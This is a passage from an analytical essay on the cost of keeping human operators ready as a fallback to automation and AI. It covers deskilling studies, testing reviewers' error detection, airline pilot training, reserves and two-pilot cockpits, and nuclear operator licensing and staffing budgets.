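The closest evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, observed procedures done without AI at several centres, before and after the centres introduced AI that helps to spot growths. Experienced doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of these procedures before the AI arrived and 22.4% afterwards, a fall of about a fifth.

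An organisation with a human fallback should fear that outcome, but the study can't show that the doctors had lost skill. Gan and Gan point out that effort, the mix of patients or other conditions may also have changed. The mix of patients matters because nobody knows how many adenomas there were to find. Suppose that 40% of patients had one before doctors began using AI. A detection rate of 28.4% would mean that doctors found one in 71% of those patients. If only 31.5% of later patients had one, equally skilled doctors would have recorded a rate of 22.4%. Once a clinic has AI, it may also choose different patients for procedures without it.

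Reduced effort is a more interesting alternative explanation because it would call for different spending. A doctor used to the AI highlighting growths may search less carefully without it, while still being able to find them. Extra practice would do little for that doctor, but feedback on missed growths might help a great deal. If the doctors did lose skill, the result is more worrying than it first appears. The study counted colonoscopies they performed without AI, so they were still getting some practice, but not enough to maintain their skill.

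A randomised rollout could separate these explanations. Gan and Gan propose giving a checking tool to teams in random order and periodically testing everyone without it. Teams still waiting for the tool would show how performance changes in its absence. Randomly assigning extra training as well would show whether training prevents a decline.

The experiment in Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) studied people acquiring a skill rather than losing one, using programmers who had to learn an unfamiliar software library. According to Singh and colleagues, those who relied on AI gained little speed on average and were worse afterwards at reading and debugging code unaided. The results varied with how people used the AI, and some ways of using it may do no harm. Bastani and colleagues (2025) found something similar among high-school students. Students with an unrestricted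 AI tutor solved more problems while they had it, but after it was removed they scored below classmates who had never had one.

Medical educators distinguish deskilling, which is losing an ability through disuse, from never-skilling, which is failing to acquire it in the first place. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites the colonoscopy study as an example of deskilling. An organisation has to budget for more practice for experienced staff if they are deskilling, and for a longer lead time if trainees are never-skilling, because trainees who rely on AI take longer to become dependable. One remedy that Singh and colleagues mention is to require trainees to handle a minimum number of cases without AI before they get access to it, which addresses only never-skilling.

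### Measuring the ability to find errors

The colonoscopy study lacked an answer key. Gan and Gan propose a test that has one, using the same measure of detection as their economic model. The organisation takes work that it has verified, plants known errors in some of it, and asks reviewers to judge every item with the automated checker switched off. The test counts hits, which are planted errors that reviewers catch, and false alarms, which are clean items that they reject. It then combines the two in the sensitivity index:

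d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, higher percentages become positive and lower ones negative. A reviewer who catches 50% of the errors and rejects 5% of the clean items has a d′ of 0 − (−1.645), or 1.645. Another reviewer who catches 80% of the errors but rejects 40% of the clean items has a d′ of 0.842 − (−0.253), or about 1.1. The second reviewer is worse at telling items with errors from clean ones, and catches more errors only by rejecting more items overall.

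In a test with 100 error cases and 100 clean ones, the first reviewer's d′ has a standard error of about 0.25. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1.16 to 2.13, which at the same false-alarm rate means catching between 32% and 68% of errors. About three quarters of the uncertainty comes from the clean cases, because a reviewer who rejects 5% of them produces only about five false alarms in 100, and two more or fewer would shift the score noticeably. Increasing the number of clean cases to 400 reduces the standard error to 0.16. Adding clean cases is therefore more useful than adding error cases, and it's also easier because no one has to invent a convincing error.

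The smaller test can show whether a team is far below a standard. Catching 90% of errors with 5% false alarms requires a d′ of 2.93, about five standard errors above this reviewer's score. But the test can't detect gradual fading. In Gan and Gan's model, a period without practice removes 15% of trained skill, which would lower this reviewer's detection rate from 50% to about 45%. An organisation would need roughly 7,000 error cases and 7,000 clean ones in each of two tests to have an 80% chance of noticing that change. After five such periods, detection would fall to 31%, and about 400 of each would be enough. Pooling results from many reviewers provides enough cases sooner but hides which reviewers have lost skill.

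Testing also takes time from other work. If a case takes ten minutes, 200 cases take a reviewer 33 hours, or nearly 2% of a working year of 1,750 hours. Some of that time may double as practice, since Tatel found that earlier tests helped preserve accuracy. Repeating the test with the checker switched on shows how much it raises reviewers' scores. If the gain is smaller than the checker's own score on the same cases implies, reviewers may be deferring to the checker or otherwise not making full use of its evidence, or they and the checker may be relying on the same information.

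The score covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. It is also a poor predictor of how the checker will perform in an outage if the test uses familiar cases and the checker tends to fail on unfamiliar ones.

### How often people need to practise

Tatel's estimates can be turned into a rough schedule. The table divides the predicted loss at each interval by the average gain from training.

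| Time without use | Accuracy gain lost | Speed gain lost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 32% | 17% |
| 6 months | 48% | 28% |
| 12 months | 79% | 48% |

On these figures, a yearly refresher would leave people with about a fifth of their trained accuracy just before each session, and a quarterly one with about two thirds. Veterans may retain more. Many of the studies trained people only until they reached a set standard, whereas the pilots in Casner and colleagues' study had flown for decades and kept their control skills with little practice. The loss may be greater for diagnosis and error-finding, because Tatel left out tasks with no physical component and the older evidence suggests that cognitive skills fade faster. It would be reasonable to start with quarterly practice of these skills and lengthen the interval only if test scores hold up.

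An organisation that knows the interval still doesn't know how much practice to pay for. For that it needs a dose-response curve, which shows how well people perform after different amounts of practice. The comparison of long-haul and short-haul pilots supplies two points, at 3.4 and 16.6 landings a month, but the two groups also differ in age, rank and aircraft. Gan and Gan conclude that no one has yet measured how people's ability to detect errors in AI work changes over the long run. An organisation could begin to draw the curve by randomly assigning reviewers to do, say, 0%, 5% or 20% of their work without AI and testing them all twice a year.

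Without that curve, t is close to a guess. By Singh and colleagues' formula, with the values used earlier, people must do more than half of the work themselves to keep their skill constant, yet most of the 747 pilots kept their hand-flying skills while doing far less by hand. For the twenty working operators from the first section, who each cost $100,000 a year, keeping them all in practice costs about $18,000 a year in wages if four hours a quarter is enough, and $400,000 if they need a day a week.

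## Airline pilots: recurrent training, spare crews and the second pilot

Airlines are the best-documented example of what it costs to keep people able to take over from automation, because regulators set much of the training and publish estimates of its cost. Airlines also pay pilots to be on call for absences and put a second pilot in every airliner cockpit. Both cost far more than the training.

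### What two to six days of training cost

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, keeps standard costs for judging whether a new rule is worth its price. According to its *Labor Cost Factors*, airline pilots have recurrent training twice a year, for one to three days each time, partly in a simulator. An examiner also watches them on one or two ordinary flights a year.

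The 1,750-hour working year used earlier contains about 219 eight-hour days, so two to six days of training take up between 0.9% and 2.7% of a pilot's time, which is t in the cost formula. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Airline and Commercial Pilots* reports that pilots fly 75 hours a month and spend another 150 on other duties. That makes a working year of 2,700 hours, which would lower t to between 0.6% and 1.8%. First officers (co-pilots) may also train less than captains. When the FAA (2013) analysed a new training rule, it described captains as training every six months and first officers every twelve.

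US airline pilots earned an average of $288,650 in May 2025, according to Wagedex's *Airline Pilots, Copilots, and Flight Engineers Salary*, which republishes official statistics. The median was $232,140, but the average is the right figure for a budget because multiplying it by the number of pilots gives the total payroll. In the FAA's figures for business-jet crews, benefits add about 30% to pay. At that rate, an average airline pilot costs about $375,000 a year in pay and benefits.

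The FAA assumed that renting a simulator costs $500 an hour in 2012 dollars (roughly $700 now), plus the cost of an instructor. The table is based on three assumptions: two pilots share the simulator and the instructor, the instructor costs as much as an average pilot, and each training visit includes one four-hour simulator session in the cheaper case and two in the more expensive one.

| Yearly cost per pilot | Two days of training | Six days of training |
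|---|---|---|
| Pilot's pay and benefits | $3,400 | $10,300 |
| Simulator | $2,800 | $5,600 |
| Instructor | $1,700 | $5,100 |
| Total | $7,900 | $21,000 |

Recurrent training therefore costs 2% to 6% of what the airline spends on employing the pilot, and the simulator and instructor account for about half the training cost. Hotels and meals, at an assumed $250 a day, would add $500 to $1,500.

The FAA also lists the flying that an airline loses while its pilots train, but adding this to the pay in the table can easily count the same cost twice. An airline with enough staff cancels no flights when a pilot trains, because it already employs someone to cover them, and the pay in the table represents the cost of that cover. Lost revenue is an extra cost only when the airline is short of pilots.

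Operators of business and charter aircraft seem to pay more. The FAA puts yearly training at $8,122 for small single-engine turboprops, $62,403 for mid-sized jets and $131,042 for the largest jets. Its text calls these figures "per-pilot", but its table gives them per aircraft. Per aircraft is more likely, since the numbers come from a commercial guide to the cost of running each aircraft. With two pilots per aircraft, training for a mid-sized jet then costs about $31,000 per pilot, about 50% more than the top of the airline estimate. If the figures are per pilot, it costs about three times as much as the top of that estimate. A small operator that buys places on somebody else's simulator course can't spread fixed costs over thousands of pilots as a large airline can, and an organisation with a handful of standby staff has the same problem.

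### The price of another half-hour of practice

In February 2009 a Colgan Air turboprop stalled on its approach to Buffalo, New York, and crashed into a house, killing 50 people. Neither pilot had noticed the airspeed falling. When the stall warning went off, the captain pulled the control column back instead of pushing it forward. A 2013 FAA rule gave airlines until 2019 to start training pilots in a simulator to recover from stalls and other upsets, and to fly by hand at low speed and during arrivals and departures. The FAA estimated that the new manoeuvres would add 30 to 45 minutes of simulator time to a recurrent session and 90 to 135 minutes to a new pilot's initial course. Recurrent classroom training grew by half an hour.

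The FAA expected the rule to cost airlines between $274.1 million and $353.7 million over the ten years from 2019 to 2028, in 2012 dollars, and to bring benefits of $689.2 million, according to World Airline News. Some press accounts, such as AVweb's *FAA Issues Final Pilot Training Rule*, gave only the upper cost, rounded to $354 million. The midpoint is about $314 million, or $31 million a year, which is roughly $300 a year for each of the 100,000 or so airline pilots in the US. So a regulator could add practice in rare emergencies for a few per cent of the existing training bill, mainly because the pilots were already coming to the simulator.

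The FAA also calculated that the total would rise to $323.1 million if simulators cost $550 an hour, and to $332.4 million at $600. Each extra $50 adds $9.3 million, which implies about 186,000 simulator hours over the decade. At the $500 rate, those hours cost $93 million, or 30% of the total. Most of the remaining cost is people's time.

To estimate the benefits, the FAA started with 11 accidents between 1988 and 2009 that better training might have prevented or made less severe. It scored how much the new training would have helped in each case, put a money value on the deaths, injuries and other losses, and projected the result forward. Airlines objected that crashes had become much rarer, and asked the FAA to count only the most recent ten years. Doing so raised the estimated benefits by about 17%. With so few accidents, the estimate depends heavily on which ones fall inside the period.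 The scores are also expert judgements, and Southwest Airlines disputed that inadequate training had caused the accidents.

A rough estimate is enough to support the conclusion, though. Preventing one crash as deadly as Colgan's would repay the ten-year cost if each life is valued at $6.3 million or more. US transport regulators normally use a figure above $6.3 million.

The cost estimate also has weaknesses. The FAA measured how long the new manoeuvres take by timing two of its own pilots, both current on the Airbus A330, in an A330 simulator. Airline pilots who are out of practice, or who fail a manoeuvre and have to repeat it, will take longer. The FAA left out travel costs because it expected airlines to fit the extra minutes into existing training days, but it checked that the benefits would still exceed the costs with an extra day of travel.

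The more serious objection was about how airlines book simulators. Several airlines said that four-hour blocks were standard, while the FAA priced time by the hour. The FAA's method is right if existing sessions have 45 minutes to spare, but if they are full, an airline might have to book another block for 45 minutes of training and pay for more than five times as many hours as it uses. At the extreme, if this happened every time, the simulator bill would rise from $93 million to about $500 million, and the rule would cost more than its estimated benefits. The FAA replied that airlines had five years to reorganise their sessions and renegotiate their contracts. That seems fair for large airlines, which control their own schedules, but less so for an operator that rents simulators.

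The estimate covers only what the rule adds to the old legal minimum, so an airline that already did the training voluntarily would appear to pay nothing for it. The FAA at first assumed that airlines with their own approved training programmes would have few costs beyond paperwork. It then examined those programmes, found that most of the new manoeuvres were missing, and added the cost for every airline.

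Regulators can also offset the cost of new training by cutting old training. A later rule from the FAA (2020) added leadership and mentoring courses for captains at a cost of $90.0 million over ten years. The same rule reduced the required hours of recurrent classroom training and changed the course for first officers becoming captains. The FAA expected these changes to save $95.5 million. Adding up the costs of successive rules without subtracting such savings overstates how much the training burden has grown.

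### Practice that comes with the job

Pilots must do a minimum amount of practice between training visits. Under US regulations, an airline may roster only pilots who have made three take-offs and three landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. Simulator landings count. A pilot who falls short must make three take-offs and landings under an examiner's supervision, one of them with a simulated engine failure, before flying passengers again.

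A short-haul pilot meets this requirement within days, at no cost to the airline. It costs money mainly for long-haul pilots, who make few landings and share them with colleagues, and for on-call pilots who are rarely needed. The minimum is also low. The long-haul captains who did worse than short-haul first officers in the simulator test described earlier had been making more than three times the required number of landings. The rule also does not require hand-flying between take-off and landing, so a pilot can leave nearly all of that part of the flight to the autopilot.

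The main weakness of airline training as a benchmark is that it leaves out the 900 hours a year pilots spend flying. Two to six days of training is enough to top up the skills of people who do the job every week, but most of their practice never appears in a training budget. An organisation that hands a task over to AI completely has to pay for that practice separately, as Bainbridge warned.

Simulator prices give some idea of what it might cost. The short-haul first officers in that simulator test had been making about 200 landings a year. If a simulator can repeatedly put a pilot on final approach, with each landing taking ten minutes, 200 landings would take 33 hours. They would cost about $30,000 in simulator and instructor time, which is more than all the recurrent training in the table. This practice would not include the experience of weather, air traffic control and minor faults that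 comes with real flights. If the standby pilot has no other duties, the airline must also pay the $375,000 salary and benefits. An organisation that budgets 2% of working time for its own standby staff because airlines do so is leaving out the practice that pilots get on regular flights.

### Why 40 new pilots can need 180 training sessions

An airline that adds pilots has to pay to train existing pilots as well as the new hires. In an FAA example, an airline with 2,000 pilots needs 2% more, so it has to hire 40. Union contracts usually start new pilots in the most junior positions and fill each higher vacancy with a pilot from the level below. Everyone who moves up has to train for the new seat.

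If the airline flies one type of aircraft, it has only two rungs, first officer and captain. Training 20 first officers as captains and the 40 new hires as first officers takes 60 sessions. With two types of aircraft, the same 40 hires require 100 sessions, and with four types, 180. In these examples, which divide the pilots evenly among the aircraft types, the number of sessions per new hire is the number of types plus a half.

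Moving to a different type generally takes 11 to 25 days. If every session in the example took that long, the airline with one type would lose three to seven pilot-years of work to training, and the airline with four types would lose nine to 21. For the airline with four types, that loss would equal up to half of its first year's gain in staff. Training is shorter when the aircraft are similar. A pilot can switch from a Boeing 777 to a 787 in five days and from a 757 to a 767 in four hours. Time savings of this size give manufacturers a reason to keep new models close to old ones, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX.

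Actual promotion ladders are less regular because some pilots turn down a promotion to keep a convenient base or a better schedule. In 1996 an airline trade association estimated, from a survey of its members, that each new hire led to five training sessions. It was arguing against a proposed rule, so it had reason to choose a high figure. The FAA thinks the average is lower now because fleets have become simpler. The number was disputed again over the 2013 rule. United Airlines said that one retirement leads to at least two initial courses, while the FAA counted one and estimated promotions and changes of aircraft separately.

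Any organisation that fills its expert standby posts from within will face a similar chain of training. When a senior reviewer leaves, it may have to train a replacement, then train someone to do the replacement's old job, and so on down to a new recruit. Hiring experts from outside avoids this only if somebody else has trained them.

When demand collapsed in 2020, US airlines offered pilots early retirement. Once it returned, the large airlines filled their vacancies by hiring from regional ones. A new airline pilot normally needs 1,500 hours of flying experience, so the regional airlines could not quickly train replacements. *Aviation Workforce* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, records that one large airline withdrew regional flights from 29 airports in 2022. Other pressures also hurt small airports, including higher operating costs and travellers choosing to drive.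 Average pay for first-year first officers at regional airlines rose from about $52 an hour in 2021 to about $93 in 2024. That increase of nearly 80% gives some idea of what it can cost an employer to let too many people go when replacements take a long time to train.

### Pilots on call

Airlines keep some pilots in reserve to cover sickness, delays and gaps in the schedule. Cleared to Dream's *A Day in the Life of a Reserve Pilot* describes a pilot at one airline who is on call for 14 hours and has two hours to reach the airport if called. On other days the pilot waits at the airport, ready to fly at short notice. Airlines typically guarantee reserve pilots a minimum monthly wage, whether or not they fly.

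Airlines seldom publish how many pilots they hold in reserve. One of the few figures comes from an anonymous pilot, ancman (2025), who wrote on an airline pilots' forum that most groups of pilots average 15% to 25% reserve coverage. This is weak evidence from someone arguing about working conditions at a single airline, so it gives only an order of magnitude. The 2,000-pilot airline would have 300 to 500 pilots in reserve. At an average of $375,000 each, they would cost $113 million to $188 million a year, or somewhat less if the guaranteed wage is below what a normal schedule pays. Recurrent training for all 2,000 pilots would cost $16 million to $42 million.

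Part of what the airline spends on reserve pilots covers flights it would have had to staff anyway. But even if reserve pilots fly half as much as their colleagues, so that only half of their cost is for standby, the airline still spends more on standby than on recurrent training. In the cost formula, H is larger than tR and E combined.

A smaller reserve isn't necessarily cheaper. When no reserve pilot is available, the airline pays regular pilots a premium to take the trip, an expense that *Operational Airline Reserve Crew Planning* (2006) describes as potentially significant. *Long-Range Reserve Crew Manpower Planning* says that using reserves badly from day to day leads an airline to hire and train more people than it needs. The consulting firm BCG counts a lack of reserve crews among the largest causes of delays and cancellations that airlines can control. An airline that cuts its reserve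 too far therefore finds out within days, when passengers are stranded, whereas fading skill goes unnoticed until somebody needs it. Delta has been adding reserve pilots and trimming its schedule after disruptions, according to the travel blog View from the Wing.

On-call duty can also reduce the coverage factor. A person waiting at home can cover 14 hours, compared with about eight at a desk, so two people can cover a whole day with some overlap. If each is on call 219 days a year, one position needs 3.3 full-time posts instead of five. The saving depends on accepting a two-hour delay, so it isn't available for tasks in which people must intervene within minutes.

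### The second pilot

The rules for airliners require two pilots even though one can fly the aircraft. An average pilot costs $375,000 a year, or about $420 per flight hour at 900 flying hours a year. The FAA's figures for business aircraft are similar, with a co-pilot costing $424 an hour on mid-sized jets and $556 on the largest ones. An airliner that flies ten hours a day needs about four pilots to fill one seat, so filling the second seat costs around $1.5 million per aircraft per year. The true cost is probably lower, because first officers earn less than captains.

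If a crash kills 150 people and each life is valued at $10 million, a second pilot who costs $420 an hour pays for itself by preventing one such crash in every 3.6 million flight hours, or about one a year in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft. This calculation leaves out the value of sharing the ordinary work and preventing less serious accidents, so the second pilot could prevent fewer crashes than this and still justify the cost.

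Aircraft manufacturers have asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to consider a more modest change, in which one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. Long flights now carry extra pilots so that crew members can rest, and each extra pilot on a twelve-hour flight costs about $5,000. But an airline saves that money only if the rules let two people cover a flight that currently needs three or four. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, a study by Dutch and German aerospace institutes under contract to EASA, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) assumed that limits on pilots' flying time would stay as they are. They therefore expected no economic benefit, while airlines and manufacturers would have to pay for new automation, procedures and training. Manufacturers have an interest in a more optimistic answer because they would sell that automation,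 whereas the institutes had no comparable stake.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that flying with one pilot in the cruise could not be shown to be as safe as flying with two. Sensors are worse than a colleague at noticing that a pilot has become ill, especially when the illness is partial or subtle. A sleeping pilot can take up to 35 minutes after waking to recover full mental performance. In the simulator experiments, the woken pilot was supposed to stay out of decisions for 15 minutes, and most participants found this rule hard to follow. Toilet breaks are also a problem, because healthy pilots go about every two hours and the proposed solo period lasted two and a half.

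A lone pilot also has nobody to catch mistakes. In one experiment, a pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the error was corrected only after the resting pilot came back and the two worked through the decision together. The second pilot therefore checks decisions as well as sharing the work, and the checking seems harder to automate. But it is far from perfect. Both Colgan pilots missed the falling airspeed, and in 1988 the two pilots of a Delta flight tried to take off from Dallas without setting the wing flaps. Two people with the same training and distractions can make the same mistake, so paying for a second pilot doesn't simply halve the risk.

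The finding does not show that single-pilot cruise is dangerous. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the planned systems, so nobody could test whether those systems would fill the gaps. Some results were reassuring. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not the solo period had been cut short. However, the resting pilot in that test was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began, and few pilots took part.

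EASA accepted the conclusion for "current cockpit design". Gilbert's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* described this as a halt until better technology arrives. The agency now wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" that monitors pilots' alertness and reduces their workload, and to prove that it makes two-pilot flights safer before anyone reconsiders crew size. Until then, airlines that adopt the new systems will pay for both the automation and the second pilot it might replace.

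## Nuclear operators: training weeks, licence rules and shift staffing

Nuclear operators get far less practice from ordinary shifts than airline pilots, who get most of theirs from ordinary flights. A power reactor runs at steady output for months, and US reactors typically stop to refuel only every 18 to 24 months, according to a 2007 cost analysis by the NRC (the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses both the plants and their operators). If six crews take turns and one crew handles each restart, each crew restarts the reactor after refuelling once every 9 to 12 years. Nuclear companies therefore have to pay for much of the practice separately, so they are a better guide than airlines to the cost of keeping people able to take over a task they rarely do.

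### Why a reactor that has stopped still needs people

Automatic systems can stop the chain reaction within seconds by dropping control rods into the core. The fuel still produces heat because the radioactive material created by fission continues to decay. This decay heat is about 6% of full power just after shutdown and about 0.5% a day later. A reactor that generates 1,000 megawatts of electricity makes about 3,000 megawatts of heat, so it must still remove about 180 megawatts at first and 15 megawatts the next day. If cooling fails, this heat is enough to melt the fuel.

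After a shutdown, operators check that the rods have gone in, keep water moving through the core and work out what went wrong. *Part 55—Operators' Licenses* (eCFR, 1987, as amended to July 2026) sets the federal rules, which base the licensing test on this kind of work. The test can require applicants to run the systems that remove decay heat, respond to alarms and explain who decides whether to activate the site's emergency plan. Later training covers losses of coolant, electrical power and shutdown cooling, as well as control rods that won't move. These skills are all part of handling a shutdown, because the reactor isn't in a safe state until operators or equipment have secured its cooling.

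Operators can also make an accident worse. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators mistakenly thought the system held too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core melted, though it would probably have survived if they had left the emergency pumps alone. Existing plants mostly try to prevent such accidents by training operators better, while many new reactor designs try to avoid depending on operators.

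### One week of training in every six

Southern Nuclear's *National Safety Month* describes how the company trains operators for its eight reactors in Georgia and Alabama. Initial training takes 18 months and combines classroom work, practical tasks and a control-room simulator. After that, operators spend one week in the classroom and simulator for every five weeks of work, for as long as they keep their licence.

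That makes t, the share of working time spent keeping up the skill, one sixth. In a working year of 1,750 hours, this is about 290 hours, or 36 eight-hour days, compared with two to six days for airline pilots. Because only five sixths of each operator's time is available for shifts, the coverage factor for filling a seat around the clock rises from 5.0 to 6.0 full-time posts (5.0 × 6/5).

The one-in-six figure is one company's practice, since federal rules don't set a minimum number of training hours for operators. It fits the fatigue rule, which limits a shift cycle to six weeks, but other companies may differ. The staffing estimate doesn't depend much on how often operators train. A plant that trained its operators one week in eight would need 5.7 posts per seat, and one that trained them one week in five would need 6.25.

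### What operators must do to keep a licence

Nuclear operators must practise more than US airline pilots, who need three landings in 90 days. To keep active status, a power-reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter. The operator must work these shifts in a position that legally requires a licence, so watching a colleague doesn't count. The minimum is 224 to 240 hours a year, or about 13% of working time.

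An operator on regular shifts meets this floor within a few weeks at no extra cost. It mainly affects managers and instructors who keep a licence alongside another job. Even for them the net cost is modest, because they replace another operator on each shift they work. The floor is based on hours on duty rather than difficult actions performed, so an operator can meet it entirely on quiet days.

Requalification is meant to fill that gap. The eCFR text lists 27 kinds of event or control action, including start-ups, leaks and instrument failures. Operators must practise 12 of them every year and the other 15 every two years, where they apply to the plant, and can do so on a simulator. The NRC can instead approve a programme based on an analysis of the operators' jobs at that plant. Either way, operators must pass a practical test every year and a written examination in each training cycle of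 up to two years. The NRC can require operators who don't pass to complete more training before they go back to work. This combination of hours, rehearsed emergencies and tests is much closer to what a human fallback needs than an hours requirement alone.

An operator who falls below the minimum can return after 40 hours on shift under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, if the rest of the qualification is up to date. This makes a former shift operator in an office job a valuable reserve. Suppose each employee costs $200,000 a year in pay and benefits. Keeping up the training would take about $33,000 of that person's time a year, and the 40 hours would add $4,600. A newly hired operator would cost $300,000 during 18 months of initial training and would not be available until it ended. An applicant who fails the licensing examination must also wait two months to reapply after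 the first failure and six months after the second.

For research and other non-power reactors, the minimum is only four hours a quarter, and an operator can return to duty after six supervised hours. The NRC evidently requires less practice where an accident would do less harm. An organisation could likewise base the training for each automated function on the harm a failure would do, instead of applying one standard to all of them.

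A licence covers only one facility and expires when the operator leaves the company that runs it, so companies can't move licensed operators freely between plants to cover a shortage. But the restriction also ties part of the training to one employer, which, by Becker's argument, makes that employer more willing to pay for it. The tie is only partial, because the NRC can waive examinations for people with extensive recent experience at a comparable plant. *Factors Affecting Hiring and Retaining the Nuclear Workforce* (Marler and Heler, 2023) lists extra pay for licence holders and other skilled staff among the measures that nuclear companies use most often to keep people.

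### Minimum crews and the people behind them

US regulations also set a minimum crew. The long-standing table in 10 CFR 50.54(m) requires a site with one operating reactor to have two senior operators, who can direct others, and two operators on every shift. At 6.0 posts per seat, those four seats require 24 licensed people, including four needed because of training.

The plant also needs trainees to replace operators who leave. Marler and Heler report that 4.1% of licensed and unlicensed nuclear operators left their companies in 2020 and 7.0% in 2022. At the higher rate, a group of 24 loses 1.7 people a year. Because initial training takes 18 months, the plant must have about 2.5 trainees at any time, even if all of them pass. At the 2020 rate, it would need 1.5. Turnover was higher at companies outside the large multi-plant fleets, which lost 10.4% of their operators and 17.3% of their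 instructors and course developers in 2022. Losing instructors is especially damaging because it slows the training of all replacements.

A fixed minimum crew size protects control-room staffing when a company cuts costs. After the attacks of September 2001, plants increased their security staff by 80% to 90% while holding total staffing steady, which left fewer people in operations, engineering and training. Between 2011 and 2021, average staffing per site fell by 17.7%, while plants kept producing about 90% of their maximum output. The staffing figures cover the whole workforce, so they don't show what happened to licensed crews, and steady output doesn't show that staff have kept their emergency skills.

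The NRC limits how much overtime a plant's crew can work. Operators on 12-hour shifts must average at least two and a half days off a week, which allows an average of up to 54 hours of work. That is well above the 40 hours assumed in the coverage factor, so a plant can cover some vacancies with overtime while trainees qualify. The limits are looser during refuelling shutdowns, but even then the rule cut the longest average week for operators from 72 hours to 67.2.

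The NRC expected the rule to cost little during normal operation beyond half a full-time post per site to draw up schedules. For refuelling periods, it assumed that contract maintenance and engineering workers could cover the operators' lost hours, since much of the work operators did then didn't require an operator. According to Marler and Heler, however, the fatigue requirements led plants to add operations, security and support staff. They don't say how many, and plants were also hiring ahead of a wave of retirements at the time. The disagreement is still a reason to treat the NRC's forecast as a lower bound, since a schedule can need more people than planned when somebody falls ill.

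### A yearly budget for one plant

The table estimates what licensed operators cost at a plant with one 1,000-megawatt reactor. The cheaper case has the legal minimum of four seats, and the more expensive one has six, since plants may staff above the minimum. Both use Southern Nuclear's training schedule and the 2022 turnover rate. The remaining inputs are assumptions: $200,000 a year per employee, four instructors in the cheaper case and eight in the other, and $1 million or $3 million a year for the simulator and its upkeep.

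| Yearly cost | Four seats | Six seats |
|---|---|---|
| Operators to fill the shifts (20 or 30 posts) | $4.0 million | $6.0 million |
| Extra operators to cover training weeks (4 or 6 posts) | $0.8 million | $1.2 million |
| Trainees (2.5 or 3.8 posts) | $0.5 million | $0.8 million |
| Instructors (4 or 8 posts) | $0.8 million | $1.6 million |
| Simulator | $1.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Total | $7.1 million | $12.6 million |

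Training accounts for $3.1 million to $6.6 million of the total. Excluding trainees' pay, it costs $108,000 to $161,000 per licensed operator, or 54% to 81% of the cost of employing one. Operators spend a sixth of their working time on training, but it costs far more than a sixth of the payroll because the cost of a simulator and its instructors is spread over only a few dozen people. The estimate is somewhat too high if the facilities also train unlicensed staff, and two identical reactors at one site could share the facilities.

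Licensed operators and their training are a small part of a nuclear plant's costs. At 90% of maximum output, the reactor generates about 7.9 million megawatt-hours a year, so they cost $0.90 to $1.60 per megawatt-hour. If the plant costs $30 per megawatt-hour to run, an assumption close to recent US averages, they make up 3% to 5% of its running costs, and training alone makes up 1% to 3%. Headcounts give a similar share without relying on assumed prices. Marler and Heler cite an international estimate of about 600 staff for a reactor of this size, and the people in the table make up 5% to 8% of that.

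How much of the $7.1 million to $12.6 million pays for standby capacity depends on what the operators do on a normal day. They also run routine tests, adjust equipment and control access to it for maintenance, which the plant would have to pay somebody to do anyway, so the full amount overstates the cost of a fallback. Counting only training would understate it, because operators are also paid to wait in the control room in case they are needed.

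Official figures cover a much smaller part of the cost. The NRC's *Final Supporting Statement for 10 CFR Part 55, Operators' Licenses* (2025) puts the industry's yearly burden at 171,299 hours and $54.3 million across 63 power sites and 31 non-power sites. That covers preparing examinations, reporting to the regulator and keeping records, but excludes operators' training time, instructors and simulators.

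The dollar figure is probably too high even for paperwork. The NRC valued each hour at $317, the rate it charges for its own staff, but an employee who costs $200,000 a year works out at about $114 an hour. At that rate the total falls to about $20 million. If the power sites did all of the work, each would spend about 2,700 hours a year on it, compared with 7,000 hours of training for the 24 operators in the cheaper case. Reducing the paperwork, as Duke Energy has asked the NRC to do for licence renewals, would therefore leave most of the cost of keeping operators competent.

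### The case for fewer operators

Crew costs matter much more for small reactors. Staffing four positions around the clock takes 24 people and costs $4.8 million a year, whatever the size of the reactor. That is about 60 cents per megawatt-hour for a 1,000-megawatt reactor, but more than $12 for a 50-megawatt reactor. Developers of small reactors therefore have a strong reason to ask for a smaller crew, or for one crew that can run several reactors.

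Such a developer can ask the NRC for an exemption from the minimum. The NRC's *FAQs for New Reactor Operator Licensing* describes the evidence the agency looks for, including an analysis of every task and performance tests of the proposed crew. The guidance emphasizes workload under challenging conditions. Performance on an average day would be weak evidence, since even a crew of one might cope with that workload.

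NuScale, a US company that designs small reactors, has gone furthest with this approach. In 2021 the NRC approved a plan for three licensed operators to run up to 12 of its reactor modules from one control room. If each module produces 50 megawatts, the three seats cost about 76 cents per megawatt-hour, close to the figure for a large reactor. The safety case depends on the modules shutting down and cooling themselves without pumps, outside power or action by operators. Its weak point would be an event that affects all 12 modules together, such as an earthquake. The three operators would have little urgent work if the modules cooled themselves, but if several needed help, the crew could face the same kind of overload as Waymo's remote agents in the San Francisco blackout.

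The NRC has since written this reasoning into a general rule. It approved Part 53, an optional way to license advanced reactors, on 26 March 2026 and published it on 30 March, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. The NRC set the rule to take effect 30 days after publication. The law firm Perkins Coie explains that a plant can use "generally licensed reactor operators" if its design meets the safety criteria without relying on human action to limit the harm from an accident. A general licence covers a category of people, so the NRC doesn't have to license each operator. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) describes the same option.

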